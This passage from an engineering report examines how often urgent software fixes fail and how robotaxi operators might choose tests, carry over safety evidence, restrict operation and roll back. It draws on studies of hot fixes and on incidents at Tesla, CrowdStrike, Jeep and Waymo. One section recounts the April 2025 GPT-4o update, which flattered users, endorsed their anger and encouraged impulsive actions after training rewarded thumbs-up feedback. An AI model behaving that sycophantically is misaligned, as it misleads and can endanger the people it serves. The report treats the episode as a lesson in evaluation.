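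Larger patches failed more often. In Beta, the typical patch that caused a regression had 141 lines, compared with 32 for a clean one, and the pattern was similar in the other two versions. This supports the advice to put as little as possible into an urgent fix.

Castelluccio and colleagues judged that more testing could have prevented about 30% of the regressions that reached users from Beta uplifts and 3 of the 12 from Release uplifts. They counted a regression as preventable if people other than the reporter could reproduce it and it either affected something widely used or showed up in automatic reports from users' computers. If those shares held for all uplifts, extra testing would have prevented a regression in two or three of every hundred uplifts. This estimate is very rough, and a robotaxi company's full validation is far more thorough than the testing Mozilla skipped. Even so,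 some regressions would get through full re-validation too, so a company should not blame all of them on the tests it deferred.

### Research on hot fixes

*Hot Fixing Software* (Hanna, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reviews 91 papers from 2000 to 2022. Many of the studies it describes measure how common or how welcome hot fixes are. At Microsoft, hot fixes resolved 3.8% of important customer problems. At Facebook and the currency trading company OANDA, releasing software more often did not lead to more hot fixes. Emergency updates to apps in the Google Play store drew a lower proportion of negative reviews. These results are mildly reassuring, but none of them measures how often hot fixes fail.

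*Exploring the relationship of a file's history and its fault-proneness* (Illes-Seifert and Paech, 2009) gives less reassurance about hasty fixes than the review by Hanna and colleagues suggests. The review reports the study as finding that a file's defects do not increase when developers change it in a hot fix. But the study, which covered nine open-source Java programs, used "hot fix" for the first 5% of the time between two releases, about 20 days on average, and counted every change in that period, urgent or not.

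They then tested whether files with more of these early changes also had more defects, and rejected the hypothesis because the link was too inconsistent. But six of the nine programs had a correlation above 0.3 in at least one release, and one had it in every release analysed. Early changes therefore seem to go with more defects only some of the time. The study cannot show whether urgent fixes are safe, because it never identified which changes were urgent fixes.

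A newer dataset, *HotBugs.jar* (Hanna, Sarro and colleagues, 2025), does identify hot fixes. A search of more than 150,000 issue reports from ten open-source Apache projects found 746 high-priority bugs that were reported on the day of a release and resolved the same day. Two assessors checked each one and confirmed 679 as hot fixes.

The researchers could reproduce only 110 of the urgent fixes, meaning that the project's tests failed on the old version and passed on the repaired one. They excluded 321 because the change was not in Java and another 141 because there were no tests. Judging by those 141, even mature projects often seem to repair urgent bugs without adding a test to show whether the repair works.

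HotBugs.jar is meant for evaluating repair tools, and a failure rate computed from it would be misleading. The selection rules leave out any urgent bug that took two days to fix, which probably removes many of the hard ones. All 110 reproducible cases are fixes that passed their tests. The assessors classed only 121 of the 679 as user-facing, so most had no direct effect on users.

The failure rates in this literature therefore describe fixes that people wrote at least ten years ago, and they do not show how often AI-written fixes fail. An AI system can write a patch much faster than a person can, but track tests and supervised driving still take just as long. If anything, faster patch writing would leave a larger share of an urgent fix untested.

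### Why the findings conflict

Data from Mozilla offer weak evidence that urgent fixes are safer than ordinary ones. Only 4% of Mozilla's uplifted issues needed more work, while Castelluccio and colleagues cite earlier research in which 24% to 33% of Mozilla issues in general took more than one patch. They infer that uplifted patches were of better quality. This may be right, but the earlier studies covered different periods and counted multiple patches differently.

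Selection probably explains part of the gap. Release managers turned down uplifts that looked risky, so the patches in the study had already been screened for risk. The typical approval for the public version took about half an hour and the typical rejection about three days, which suggests managers approved clear cases quickly and hesitated over the rest. Urgent fixes may also be smaller and get more attention from reviewers.

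But close attention can also make an urgent fix seem worse than routine changes when it is equally good. If engineers watch the fix for weeks and barely look at routine changes, they will find a larger share of the fix's faults.

The difficulty of the bug also affects whether a fix works. Rwemalika, Kintis and colleagues, in *An industrial study on the differences between pre-release and post-release bugs*, examined 37 projects at a bank and found that bugs discovered after release were more complex to fix than those found before. At Mozilla, the uplifts to the public version that failed completely were often meant to fix crashes that developers could not easily reproduce, so they had to guess at the cause.

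Urgent fixes can fail more often than routine ones even if haste does no harm, because more of them may address hard bugs. Suppose fixes for hard bugs fail 20% of the time and fixes for easy bugs 5% of the time, whether or not they are rushed. If 60% of urgent fixes but only 10% of routine ones address hard bugs, 14% of urgent fixes will fail, about twice the 6.5% rate for routine fixes.

The same problem distorts the evidence on expertise. In the two earlier test versions, Mozilla uplifts that caused regressions were more likely to have been written by experienced developers. Release managers attributed this to experts being given the difficult work, and one described calling in experts as a warning sign.

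A fair comparison would match urgent and routine fixes for the difficulty of the bug, the size of the change, the part of the software and the programmer's familiarity with it. Researchers would have to search equally hard for failures in both groups, over the same length of time, and record how severe each failure was. By the usual statistical standards, they would also need about 550 fixes in each group to tell a failure rate of 8% from one of 4%.

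A company can learn more from fewer cases if it completes full re-validation after each early release and counts how often the deferred tests find a fault that the earlier ones missed. This compares each fix with itself, so the difficulty of the bug doesn't affect the comparison. It also measures how much protection the company gave up by shipping early, which is what it most needs to know.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta 10.3

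On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta to a limited group of owners. The system handles some driving tasks while a driver supervises. By the next morning, Tesla had reports of cars giving false collision warnings and braking hard for no reason.

The fault began with two computer chips that were supposed to share information but could lose contact when one was in a low-power sleep state. According to Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, image-recognition software on that chip then ran less consistently and could miscalculate the speed of other vehicles. The car's emergency braking system responded to a danger that did not exist. Tesla apparently had not tested the new software on a car whose chips had been asleep.

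Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it and returned the others to version 10.2, according to Fox Business' *Tesla 'software communication error' prompts recall of nearly 12,000 US vehicles*. It also temporarily switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking in the affected cars. This stopped the false braking but also removed protection against real collisions. This was defensible for a day or two with a driver at the wheel, but a driverless robotaxi could not reasonably keep running without emergency braking.

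Tesla then released version 10.3.1. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 U.S. Vehicles Over Software Communication Error* (2021) reports that the recall covered 11,704 cars. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Fixes Full Self-Driving Beta Software Issue* (2021) notes that, by early November, Tesla reported that later updates had fixed practically all of them. Recovery therefore took less than two weeks. Version 10.3 was a new beta release, and only 10.3.1 was an urgent fix.

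### The CrowdStrike content update

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the computer. The company frequently sends this software content updates, which are configuration data describing suspicious behaviour. In February 2024 it introduced a new kind of content with 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch went unnoticed for almost five months.

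In the tests, the 21st field always contained a wildcard, an entry that matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The new content passed a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike released one update based on it that day and three more in April, and all four worked. On 19 July the company released two more, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The automatic validator approved that update because its design was also based on the assumption that 21 values existed. Customers' computers tried to read the missing value, accessed invalid memory, and crashed.

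A test with a real value in the 21st field would have exposed the fault before release, and so would running the new content through the actual program. CrowdStrike also did not stage the release of the content, although it did stage updates to the program itself. Its engineers had relied on the March tests, the validator and the success of earlier updates, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Those successes were weak evidence because none of the earlier updates had used the 21st field.

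CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had crashed before they could download the correction, and staff had to repair many machines by hand. About 99% of the usual number were back online by 29 July, ten days later. A robotaxi company should likewise distinguish the time it takes to withdraw a bad update from the time it takes to get every stranded car moving again.

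CrowdStrike described the update as part of regular operations, though the company sent it through a channel built for speed. The urgent fix was the hotfix it later prepared for the program itself, due by 9 August.

### The Jeep update that cut drive power

In October 2025, some Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids lost drive power after an over-the-air update. The update went out on 10 October, according to *Jeep Recalls 24,238 Wrangler 4xe PHEVs After OTA Update Causes Power Loss*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. It changed the software in the telematics module, which handles the car's outside communications. *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue* explains that incomplete communication between this module and the hybrid system's processor could make the processor reset. If that happened while the car was moving, it could lose drive power.

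Jeep's parent company, Stellantis, opened an investigation on 14 October. The same day, NHTSA told the company about more than 200 complaints, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). That is nearly one complaint for every 120 cars in four days, which suggests the fault was not especially rare. The company has not said publicly which test it missed, but the obvious candidate is a drive with the new telematics software and the hybrid processor running together. Engineers who saw the update as a change to the communications box may not have thought to test whether the car kept moving.

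The recall, reported on 17 October, covered 24,238 cars in the United States. Particle.news reports that Stellantis changed a setting on its servers as an interim measure and began rolling the update back. The company was still developing a permanent remedy when it mailed letters to owners on 20 November, almost six weeks after the update, according to *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025), a copy of the recall record. The update appears to have been routine.

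None of these three failures began with an urgent fix, so they are not evidence that urgency causes regressions. In each case, the problem arose where two parts interacted: two chips, a data file and the program that read it, or two control units. A test of either part alone would probably have passed. A hurried team is tempted to skip testing the parts together because only one of them has changed.

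### How far this applies to autonomous vehicles

There may be no public failure rate for fixes to autonomous vehicles. Recall reports describe some failures, such as Waymo's school bus fault, which recurred after a first fix. But calculating a rate also requires the total number of fixes, including those that worked. Counting recalls alone would make fixes look far worse than they are if most succeed without being reported, or better if companies correct many bad fixes without filing a report.

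The failure rates in the Mozilla and operating system studies are still a reasonable starting point for a robotaxi company with no record of its own. Such a company would be unwise to assume that an urgent fix has less than about a 10% chance of failing in some way, though most failures would probably be minor. The chance of a regression that injures someone should be much lower, but neither study measured anything like it.

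The findings that unfamiliar code and interactions between components cause trouble should apply to any large program. Patch size is less useful for a retrained perception model, which has no short list of changed lines to count.

Failures are also easier to notice in a browser than in a robotaxi. Firefox has a huge number of users, and a crash generates a report. A robotaxi that has become slightly worse at detecting cyclists at dusk may drive for weeks before the fault causes an incident. The same regression rate would therefore look lower in a robotaxi fleet, and the undetected faults could be the most dangerous.

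On the other hand, robotaxi companies record nearly everything their cars do and can replay old drives through new software, which Mozilla could not do with its users' browsing. They also control their whole fleet, so a careful company might well do better than the published rates, but it would need a long record to prove it. If it shipped 20 urgent fixes without a failure, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in seven such fixes fail.

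## Deciding which tests to repeat after a change

An urgent fix leaves time for only some of the tests that a full release would get. To choose them, engineers first do a *change impact analysis* to identify the functions, hazards and safety evidence that the change could affect. They then run the tests most likely to expose problems in those areas and consider deferring the others.

### Tracing a new rule for buses

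Suppose a company's robotaxis keep cutting in front of city buses that are leaving their stops. The cars give way only once a bus starts to move, which is too late if it pulls out quickly. An engineer changes the rule so that the cars give way once a bus's indicator has been flashing for one second.

The analysis starts with a full comparison of the old and new software, including settings and outside libraries, because the engineer's description of the change is not enough. Here the team finds a second difference, in how long a vehicle must stand still before the software treats it as parked and drives around it. The engineer raised this time from 5 seconds to 15 so that the car would not drive around a stopped bus too soon.

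The team then looks for every function that uses the changed code or settings. The new rule affects only buses, but the 15-second wait applies to all stopped vehicles, so the car will also wait longer behind delivery vans. For each function, the team asks how it could now hurt someone, then checks whether the evidence for the safety-case claims about those hazards still holds. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting claims after a change into valid, invalid and uncertain.

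| Function | Hazard | Claim in the safety case | State of the old evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way to buses | The car hits a bus leaving its stop | The car gives way to departing buses | Invalid, because the rule is new |
| Braking | A following driver runs into the car | The car rarely brakes hard without need | Uncertain, because the car will brake for more buses |
| Passing stopped vehicles | The car holds up an ambulance behind a parked van | The car soon clears a blocked lane | Invalid, because it now waits three times as long |
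| Detecting pedestrians | The car hits a passenger stepping out from behind a bus | The car detects pedestrians in time | Uncertain, because the car will spend more time near bus stops |
| Locking the doors | A passenger falls out | The doors stay locked while the car moves | Valid |

The pedestrian row is easy to miss because nobody changed the detection software. The software may work as before, but the company measured its performance on a mix of situations that the new rule changes.

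Changing one safeguard can also require changing another. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that taxis using a learned perception system. Its operator lets the aircraft drift further off course before switching that system off, so a later safeguard has to be delayed too. The estimated risk of one harmful outcome rises by about 49%. An engineer who looked only at the first safeguard would miss part of the effect.

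Teams can overestimate or underestimate what a change affects. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found existing impact analyses overly pessimistic. If engineers mark nearly everything as affected, they learn nothing about what to test first. Overlooking a link is more dangerous, because nobody runs the test that would have exposed the problem. As a precaution, someone can argue against each "valid" entry. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call a reason for doubting a claim a *defeater* and build such reasons into their safety-argument templates. For the door locks, a defeater might be that the new software starts up more slowly and leaves them unpowered for a moment.

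### Tools that reopen part of a safety case

Tracing links by hand is slow when a safety case has hundreds of claims. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) describes a way to label the argument so that a program can flag suspect evidence for engineers to examine. This is similar to how a build tool recompiles only the files whose inputs have changed.

*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) goes further by having the software rerun the checks, with an automated parking system as the example. When someone changes a requirement, the tool reruns the checks on the claims that directly depend on it. It rechecks indirectly affected claims only if the new results differ from the old ones. In the bus example, if the braking tests produced the same results as before, the tool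 would not recheck any claim that relied only on those results.

This saves work only if someone has recorded the right links. Sorokin and colleagues had to write theirs by hand, which they found manageable for simple workflows. They did not assess how much each piece of evidence could be trusted. The framework from Abeywickrama and colleagues would also label each claim with the cost of renewing its evidence, so that engineers could weigh cost against danger when deciding what to redo first. So far they have built only the part that covers the original design, using a nuclear inspection robot as the example.

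Many carmakers may not have the links. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, say that in their experience the industry widely treats the safety argument as something to finish at the end of development. They want developers to build the argument alongside the vehicle and maintain it after release. A company that has not done this will find it hard to reconstruct the links quickly when it discovers a dangerous fault.

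### Choosing tests and ordering them

*Test selection* means running some tests and leaving out the rest. Selection is *safe* if, under stated assumptions, it never drops an existing test that could reveal a fault in the new version. *Test prioritisation* keeps every test but orders them so that failures are likely to appear early. If time runs out halfway through the list, the team has in effect selected the first half.

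Rothermel and Harrold describe a well-known method of safe selection in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997). Engineers record which parts of the old code each test runs. After a change, they repeat every test that ran code the change altered or removed. A test that never reaches the changed code should behave exactly as before, so repeating it would reveal nothing.

Suppose the robotaxi company has 10,000 simulated drives. The car runs the bus rule in 600 of them, uses the waiting time in 900, and does both in 250. Safe selection would keep the 1,250 drives in which the car does at least one of these. Prioritisation would run all 10,000, perhaps starting with those 1,250.

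The argument for dropping the other 8,750 drives depends on several assumptions:

- The old version really did pass them, and they still describe what the car should do.
- Nothing changed except the code the engineers compared.
- The same input always makes the software do the same thing.

Driving software often breaks the last of these because its parts run at the same time and compete for processor time. If the new bus rule takes a few extra milliseconds, the car might brake slightly later for a cyclist on a street with no buses, and a trace of which code ran would not show the connection.

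Safe selection also chooses only from tests a company already has. If no simulated drive puts an ambulance behind a parked van, the method will not add one. CrowdStrike's faulty update got through for a similar reason, because no test had used a real value in the 21st field. The impact analysis starts from hazards, so it can reveal a claim that has no suitable test.

### The CRISP study

In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on simulated driver assistance. Their method, CRISP, ranks tests by how narrowly the car passed each one before the update. If the rules require a gap of at least 20 metres to the car in front, a test in which the gap shrank to 21 metres comes before one in which it never fell below 50.

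The test suite had 224 tests covering seven vehicle models, 22 driving scenarios and two functions, cruise control and lane keeping. The original software passed every test. Five updates, made one at a time, each caused some tests to fail.

Ranking by margin generally exposed failures earlier than random order. On a scale where 1 is best, it scored 0.74 on average, against 0.49 for random order and 0.69 for the best earlier method. But after an update that halved the following distance, it took nine tests to find the first failure, compared with about three in random order. How narrowly a test passed under the old rules is a poor predictor of failure when the update changes those rules.

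CRISP can also skip tests. If all seven vehicles passed a scenario by similar margins, it runs only the vehicle with the narrowest margin and applies the result to the other six. At the most aggressive setting, it runs one vehicle per scenario regardless of the margins. The table shows how many of the failing tests this setting found, including those it inferred from another vehicle's failure.

| Update | Tests that failed | Share found |
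|---|---|---|
| Cruise control brakes with 10% of its force | 46 of 133 | 85% |
| Cruise control follows at half the distance and brakes less | 23 of 133 | 96% |
| Lane keeping steers with 10% of its capability | 33 of 91 | 82% |
| Lane keeping plans fewer steps ahead | 25 of 91 | 32% |
| Lane keeping responds less to curves ahead | 7 of 91 | 100% |

The average is 78.8%, for a saving of about 3.3 hours per update. A more cautious setting still saved time on the cruise control updates and missed nothing, but the researchers found no setting that did both for lane keeping.

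The study's detection rates are more reliable than its times. It gives 59 hours for the full set of tests, but about 15 and 9.5 hours for the two halves, which add up to less than 25. The researchers also say that the tests take about the same time each, in which case running one vehicle in seven should save far more than the reported 26% to 30%.

A company using this shortcut would still have blocked all five updates, because each failed at least one test in the reduced set. But after the fourth update, its engineers would have known about only 8 of the 25 failures. If they had repaired those 8 and rerun the same reduced set, they could have gotten a clean result and released software that still failed many of the other 17 tests.

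A subtler fault might make only one test fail. Suppose one fix in ten has such a fault, and the reduced set has a 78.8% chance of exposing it. Among fixes that pass the reduced set, about one in 43 would still contain a fault that the full set would have caught. If the chance of exposing it is only 32%, that rises to about one in 14. A company might accept that risk if the missed test checks for jerky braking at low speed, but probably not if it checks for collisions with pedestrians.

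The shortcut would also save a robotaxi company less than it would save a carmaker, because most robotaxi fleets have only one or two vehicle models. Ranking the tests should be more useful to robotaxi companies. It takes little effort, since the old margins are already on file, and it drops no tests.

### How much confidence carries over

Even a company that runs every simulation has little road experience with the new version. Building that experience from nothing can take years under the zero-failure rule. The old version's record should count as some evidence about the new one, and researchers at City, University of London have tried to work out how much weight to give it.

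Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) show in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* how a safe record supports further driving when the software stays the same. If engineers start out 92% sure that a system has no fault that could cause an accident, and a fleet of constant size then runs for two months without an accident, they can be 95% confident of no accidents in the next ten months. As with the zero-failure rule, a software change undermines this calculation unless the company convincingly shows that the change did not make the vehicle less safe.

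Nobody can be certain of that, so the remaining doubt has to go into the calculation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple formula for a new system whose safety claim might be wrong. Adapted to a software fix, it becomes:

highest expected risk = p × old limit + (1 − p) × worst plausible rate

Here p is the company's confidence that the new version still meets the old limit. Suppose the old version injured someone no more than once in 10 million miles. The company is 95% sure that the new version meets that limit, but if it doesn't, the rate could be as high as one injury in 100,000 miles. The result is 0.95 × 0.0000001 + 0.05 × 0.00001, or about six injuries per 10 million miles, which is six times the old limit. More than four-fifths of that rate comes from the 5% chance that the new version doesn't meet the limit.

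If the old version were ten times safer, the result would barely improve, staying at about five injuries per 10 million miles. The company would do better to look for evidence that the fix did no harm, or to rule out the worst outcomes. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, 100 test cars could drive 300,000 miles in about five days. If the new version drove that far without an injury, the same method would give about 1.6 injuries per 10 million miles.

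The choice of p matters a great deal. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, would base it on how often similarly approved fixes have made similar systems less reliable. Given the rates of faulty fixes in browsers and operating systems, 95% is plausible for a small change to a rule, since most regressions would not make a car more dangerous overall. It would be optimistic for a large, rushed change.

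Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, found that before a new version has run at all, the confidence a company can guarantee in the new version's safety never exceeds its confidence that the change did no harm. If the company is 90% confident that the change did no harm, even a billion perfect miles with the old version cannot raise the guaranteed confidence above 90%.

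More evidence from the old version can reduce the guaranteed confidence in the new one. Suppose a company knows only that 90% of its new versions are at least as safe as the ones they replace. The safer the old version proves to be, the more likely it is that its successor is one of the few that are less safe. This problem does not arise if the company can argue that the fix is probably an improvement *however* good the old version was. An independent emergency brake that only adds protection might meet this condition. The bus rule probably does not, because it prevents one kind of collision and may cause another.

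Prior confidence still greatly reduces the driving needed. In the 2022 paper by Bishop and colleagues, a company is already 90% sure that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. It would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Driving 69 million miles would still take 100 cars about three years.

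Test results from before a change can count for much less after it. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated that 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios before a change could replace only about 120 after it. Their example was a move from winter to summer driving with the same software, and they left software updates for later work. A company should not assume that earlier results would count for more after a software fix.

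The original failure should also stay in the test record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about systems that fail during a test and are then repaired. They found that keeping the earlier results, including the failure, and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count.

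Suppose the company starts with no view about the true failure rate and wants the expected chance of failing at the next bus to be one in 1,000. It needs 998 encounters with no failures, or 1,998 with one. If the car failed at its 100th bus, starting the count again would take 998 more encounters, and keeping the record would take 1,898. If the car failed at its 1,500th bus, starting again would still take 998 more, but keeping the record would take only 498. A cautious company would calculate both numbers and use the larger.

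### Retrained models

Choosing which tests to repeat is harder if the fix retrains a learned model. Suppose the cars cut in front of buses because the perception model missed dim indicators, and the company retrains it with more pictures of dim indicators. The model also detects cyclists, traffic lights and road workers, and retraining can change how it handles any of them. Nearly every driving test uses the model, so safe selection would correctly keep nearly every test and save almost no time.

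A model update can raise average accuracy while introducing new failures. Suppose the old model handled 9,500 of 10,000 recorded scenes correctly and the new one handles 9,600. The update might have fixed 300 scenes and broken 200. Each of those 200 is a *negative flip*, a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one does not. If most of them involve cyclists at dusk, the update could be dangerous despite its higher accuracy.

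Yan, Xiong and colleagues measured negative flips in image recognition in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). When they replaced an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one, accuracy on a standard set of photographs rose by about six percentage points, but about 4% of all the photographs went from right to wrong. They reduced these flips by training the new network to agree with the old one where the old one had been right.

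The rate can be much higher. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 84% of the time and the June version 51%, so at least 33% of the answers went from right to wrong. This happened partly because the June version responded less well to requests to reason step by step, a change unrelated to prime numbers.

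Neither figure predicts how often a retrained robotaxi would crash, because a car's cameras capture the same cyclist in many successive images, and one wrong label may do no harm. But a company can measure its own negative flips by running both versions on the same recordings and listing every case that got worse. Since missing two children is worse than misreading 200 shop signs, the company should sort that list by the harm each error could cause.

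A better model can also make the whole car less safe. Many autonomous vehicles have a separate safety monitor that brakes if the main software misses a hazard. Bishop and colleagues (2022) note that nobody can judge a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it protects. Suppose the old model missed 100 obstacles in testing and the monitor caught 95 of them. The retrained model misses only 50, but these are harder to detect, and the monitor catches 40. The number missed by both has doubled from 5 to 10. Engineers therefore need to test the model and monitor together after retraining, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

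Bishop and colleagues also warn that repeated repairs to a learned system may make its failure rate go up and down without clearly improving it. This favours a hand-written rule over retraining for an urgent fix, where a rule is enough. The company could have its cars slow down near any bus at a stop, then retrain the model for a later release with full re-validation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

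*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a common argument for releasing an updated language model. Earlier versions have been used safely for over a year, and the new one does at least as well on the same safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is safe too. The paper points out that this inference depends on how well the benchmarks cover real use.

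OpenAI relied on similar reasoning when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap and began returning users to the previous version on 28 April.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with an OpenAI model update. The update had done well in standard evaluations, and the users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements were favourable.

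The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Running the same tests for longer would probably not have helped, because they did not measure sycophancy.

This was a routine update, and a flattering chatbot poses a different danger from a car that fails to detect a bus. But a robotaxi company could easily make the same mistake with its test drivers. If several of them say the new version feels hesitant near cyclists and every measurement looks normal, the company may be measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let such concerns block a release even when the measurements looked good.

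### A minimum test set for an urgent fix

The minimum set of tests below is for a small change to a hand-written rule, such as the one for buses. If the fix retrains a shared perception model, the set should include every perception test. The last column gives the source of each item or marks it as inference.

| Before release | For the bus fix | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two versions in full | Find the changed waiting time as well as the new rule | Inference from the assumptions behind safe selection |
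| Reproduce the fault | Replay every recorded case; the old version must fail and the new one pass | Hanna and colleagues' test for a reproducible fix |
| Run every test that reaches the changed code | All 1,250 simulated drives | Rothermel and Harrold |
| Write a test for each affected hazard that lacks one | An ambulance behind a parked van | Inference from the impact analysis |
| Run the other tests in order of their old margins until time runs out | Start with the narrowest passes | Bombarda and colleagues for the order; stopping early is inference |
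| List every case that got worse | Allow none that could injure someone | Yan and colleagues for the measure; the limit is inference |
| Drive the complete car on a track, including from a cold start | Buses pull out in front of it, with the safety monitor on | Inference from the Tesla and Jeep failures |
| Ask the test drivers for objections | One serious objection stops the release | OpenAI for the principle; the threshold is inference |

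The deferred tests need to be scheduled before the fix goes out. The deadlines here are all inferred from how long each kind of test takes and how soon its results would be useful.

| Time after release | Deferred work | Reason for the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | All remaining simulated drives | They need computers but no cars or drivers |
| 3 days | All remaining track tests | They can expose timing and braking problems that a simulator misses |
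| 7 days | 300,000 miles of supervised driving | 100 cars need five days, which leaves two spare |
| 14 days | New evidence for every invalid or uncertain claim, checked by an independent reviewer | The reviewer needs the results of the other tests |

Until the cars finish the supervised driving, the company is accepting the higher injury rate calculated earlier, about six per 10 million miles instead of 1.6. Whoever signs the risk acceptance should see both rates. A failed test should end the acceptance, just as a missed deadline does.

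## Restricting operation, rolling back and releasing in stages

An operator can avoid exposing its whole fleet to the higher injury rate while the deferred tests are unfinished. It can keep the cars away from the situations that trigger the fault, return them to an older version, or release the new version to only a few of them at first. All of these measures can go wrong, and an operator that has never practised them will probably discover the problems during an emergency.

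### Keeping cars away from the fault

A restriction narrows the operational design domain, so the cars drive fewer miles or meet fewer of the situations that trigger the fault. For example, an operator can keep the robotaxis that misread hand-held stop signs away from roadworks. The driving code stays the same, so existing test results and road miles still count as evidence for the roads that remain open. The operator can also impose a restriction within hours, before anyone knows the cause of the fault.

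But the restriction itself needs testing, because it can easily be incomplete. If the company takes its list of roadworks from city permits, a crew repairing a burst water main may not be on it yet. A car may already be halfway down a street when the company closes it, or the route planner may treat the closure as a preference and send cars through when the detour is long. Engineers can look for these gaps by replaying last month's trips with the restriction switched on and counting how many encounters with road workers remain. A map change is also an update to the whole fleet, so it could cause a widespread failure, as a configuration data update did in CrowdStrike's outage.

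Closing one type of road to autonomous cars moves their driving to other roads. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC13 Houston, 2026) reports that Waymo kept its service running on surface streets after some of its cars entered closed freeway construction zones. Cars meet far more pedestrians on surface streets than on freeways.

Suppose a company closes five miles of fast road that sometimes floods, and 1,000 trips a day take a seven-mile detour through side streets. If the cars injure someone once in 2 million miles on the fast road and once in a million on the side streets, the detour raises expected injuries from 0.0025 to 0.007 a day. If the road floods on one rainy day in 50, and a flood would injure one person on average, the closure prevents an expected 0.02 injuries per rainy day, more than four times what the detour adds. On dry days the detour only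 adds risk. The company should therefore close the road when rain is likely and reopen it afterwards, which means relying on the forecast.

### Waymo's flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept the car away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said the fault was that its cars might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

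Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected cars by the end of the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The filing calls the excluded conditions "additional", which suggests that Waymo already had some limits for floods and that those limits had not kept this car out of the water. Waymo also paused its San Antonio service while it reviewed its flood monitoring, according to Traffic Technology Today.

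Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April. The filing, dated 6 May, described the restrictions as an interim remedy and gave no permanent one. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report once it could describe the remedy. Waymo does not appear to have done so by early December, more than seven months after the flood.

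Waymo's cars have had trouble with water since. Traffic Technology Today reported that in early May one stalled at a wet stretch of road in Austin while human drivers in the next lane went through without difficulty. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) collects local reports of what happened on 18 November, when heavy rain flooded parts of the city. One car stopped in front of a spouting manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes, forcing other drivers into deeper water to get past. A passenger reported spending an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times. Remote staff needed half an hour to move another car into the right-hand lane. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day, but only after its cars had begun blocking streets.

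These cars stopped, so the recalled fault does not seem to have returned. Waymo's limits may not have applied to these streets, because they covered higher-speed roads where flash floods might occur, according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*. But the episode shows a weakness of restrictions that depend on the weather, because someone has to bring the cars in before the water rises, and in San Francisco that happened too late. Stopping was safer for the passengers than driving into a flood, but it made the road more dangerous for everyone behind the cars.

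The missing permanent remedy may matter little if the restrictions work well, but they rely on people and forecasts every time it rains.

### Going back to an earlier version

A rollback is attractive mainly because the older version has a service record, while an urgent fix has only test results. If the invented fleet of 4,000 cars ran on the older version for two months, it covered about 24 million miles, and the company knows which faults appeared and roughly how often. The company also doesn't need to understand the new fault to roll back, only to know that it arrived with the new version.

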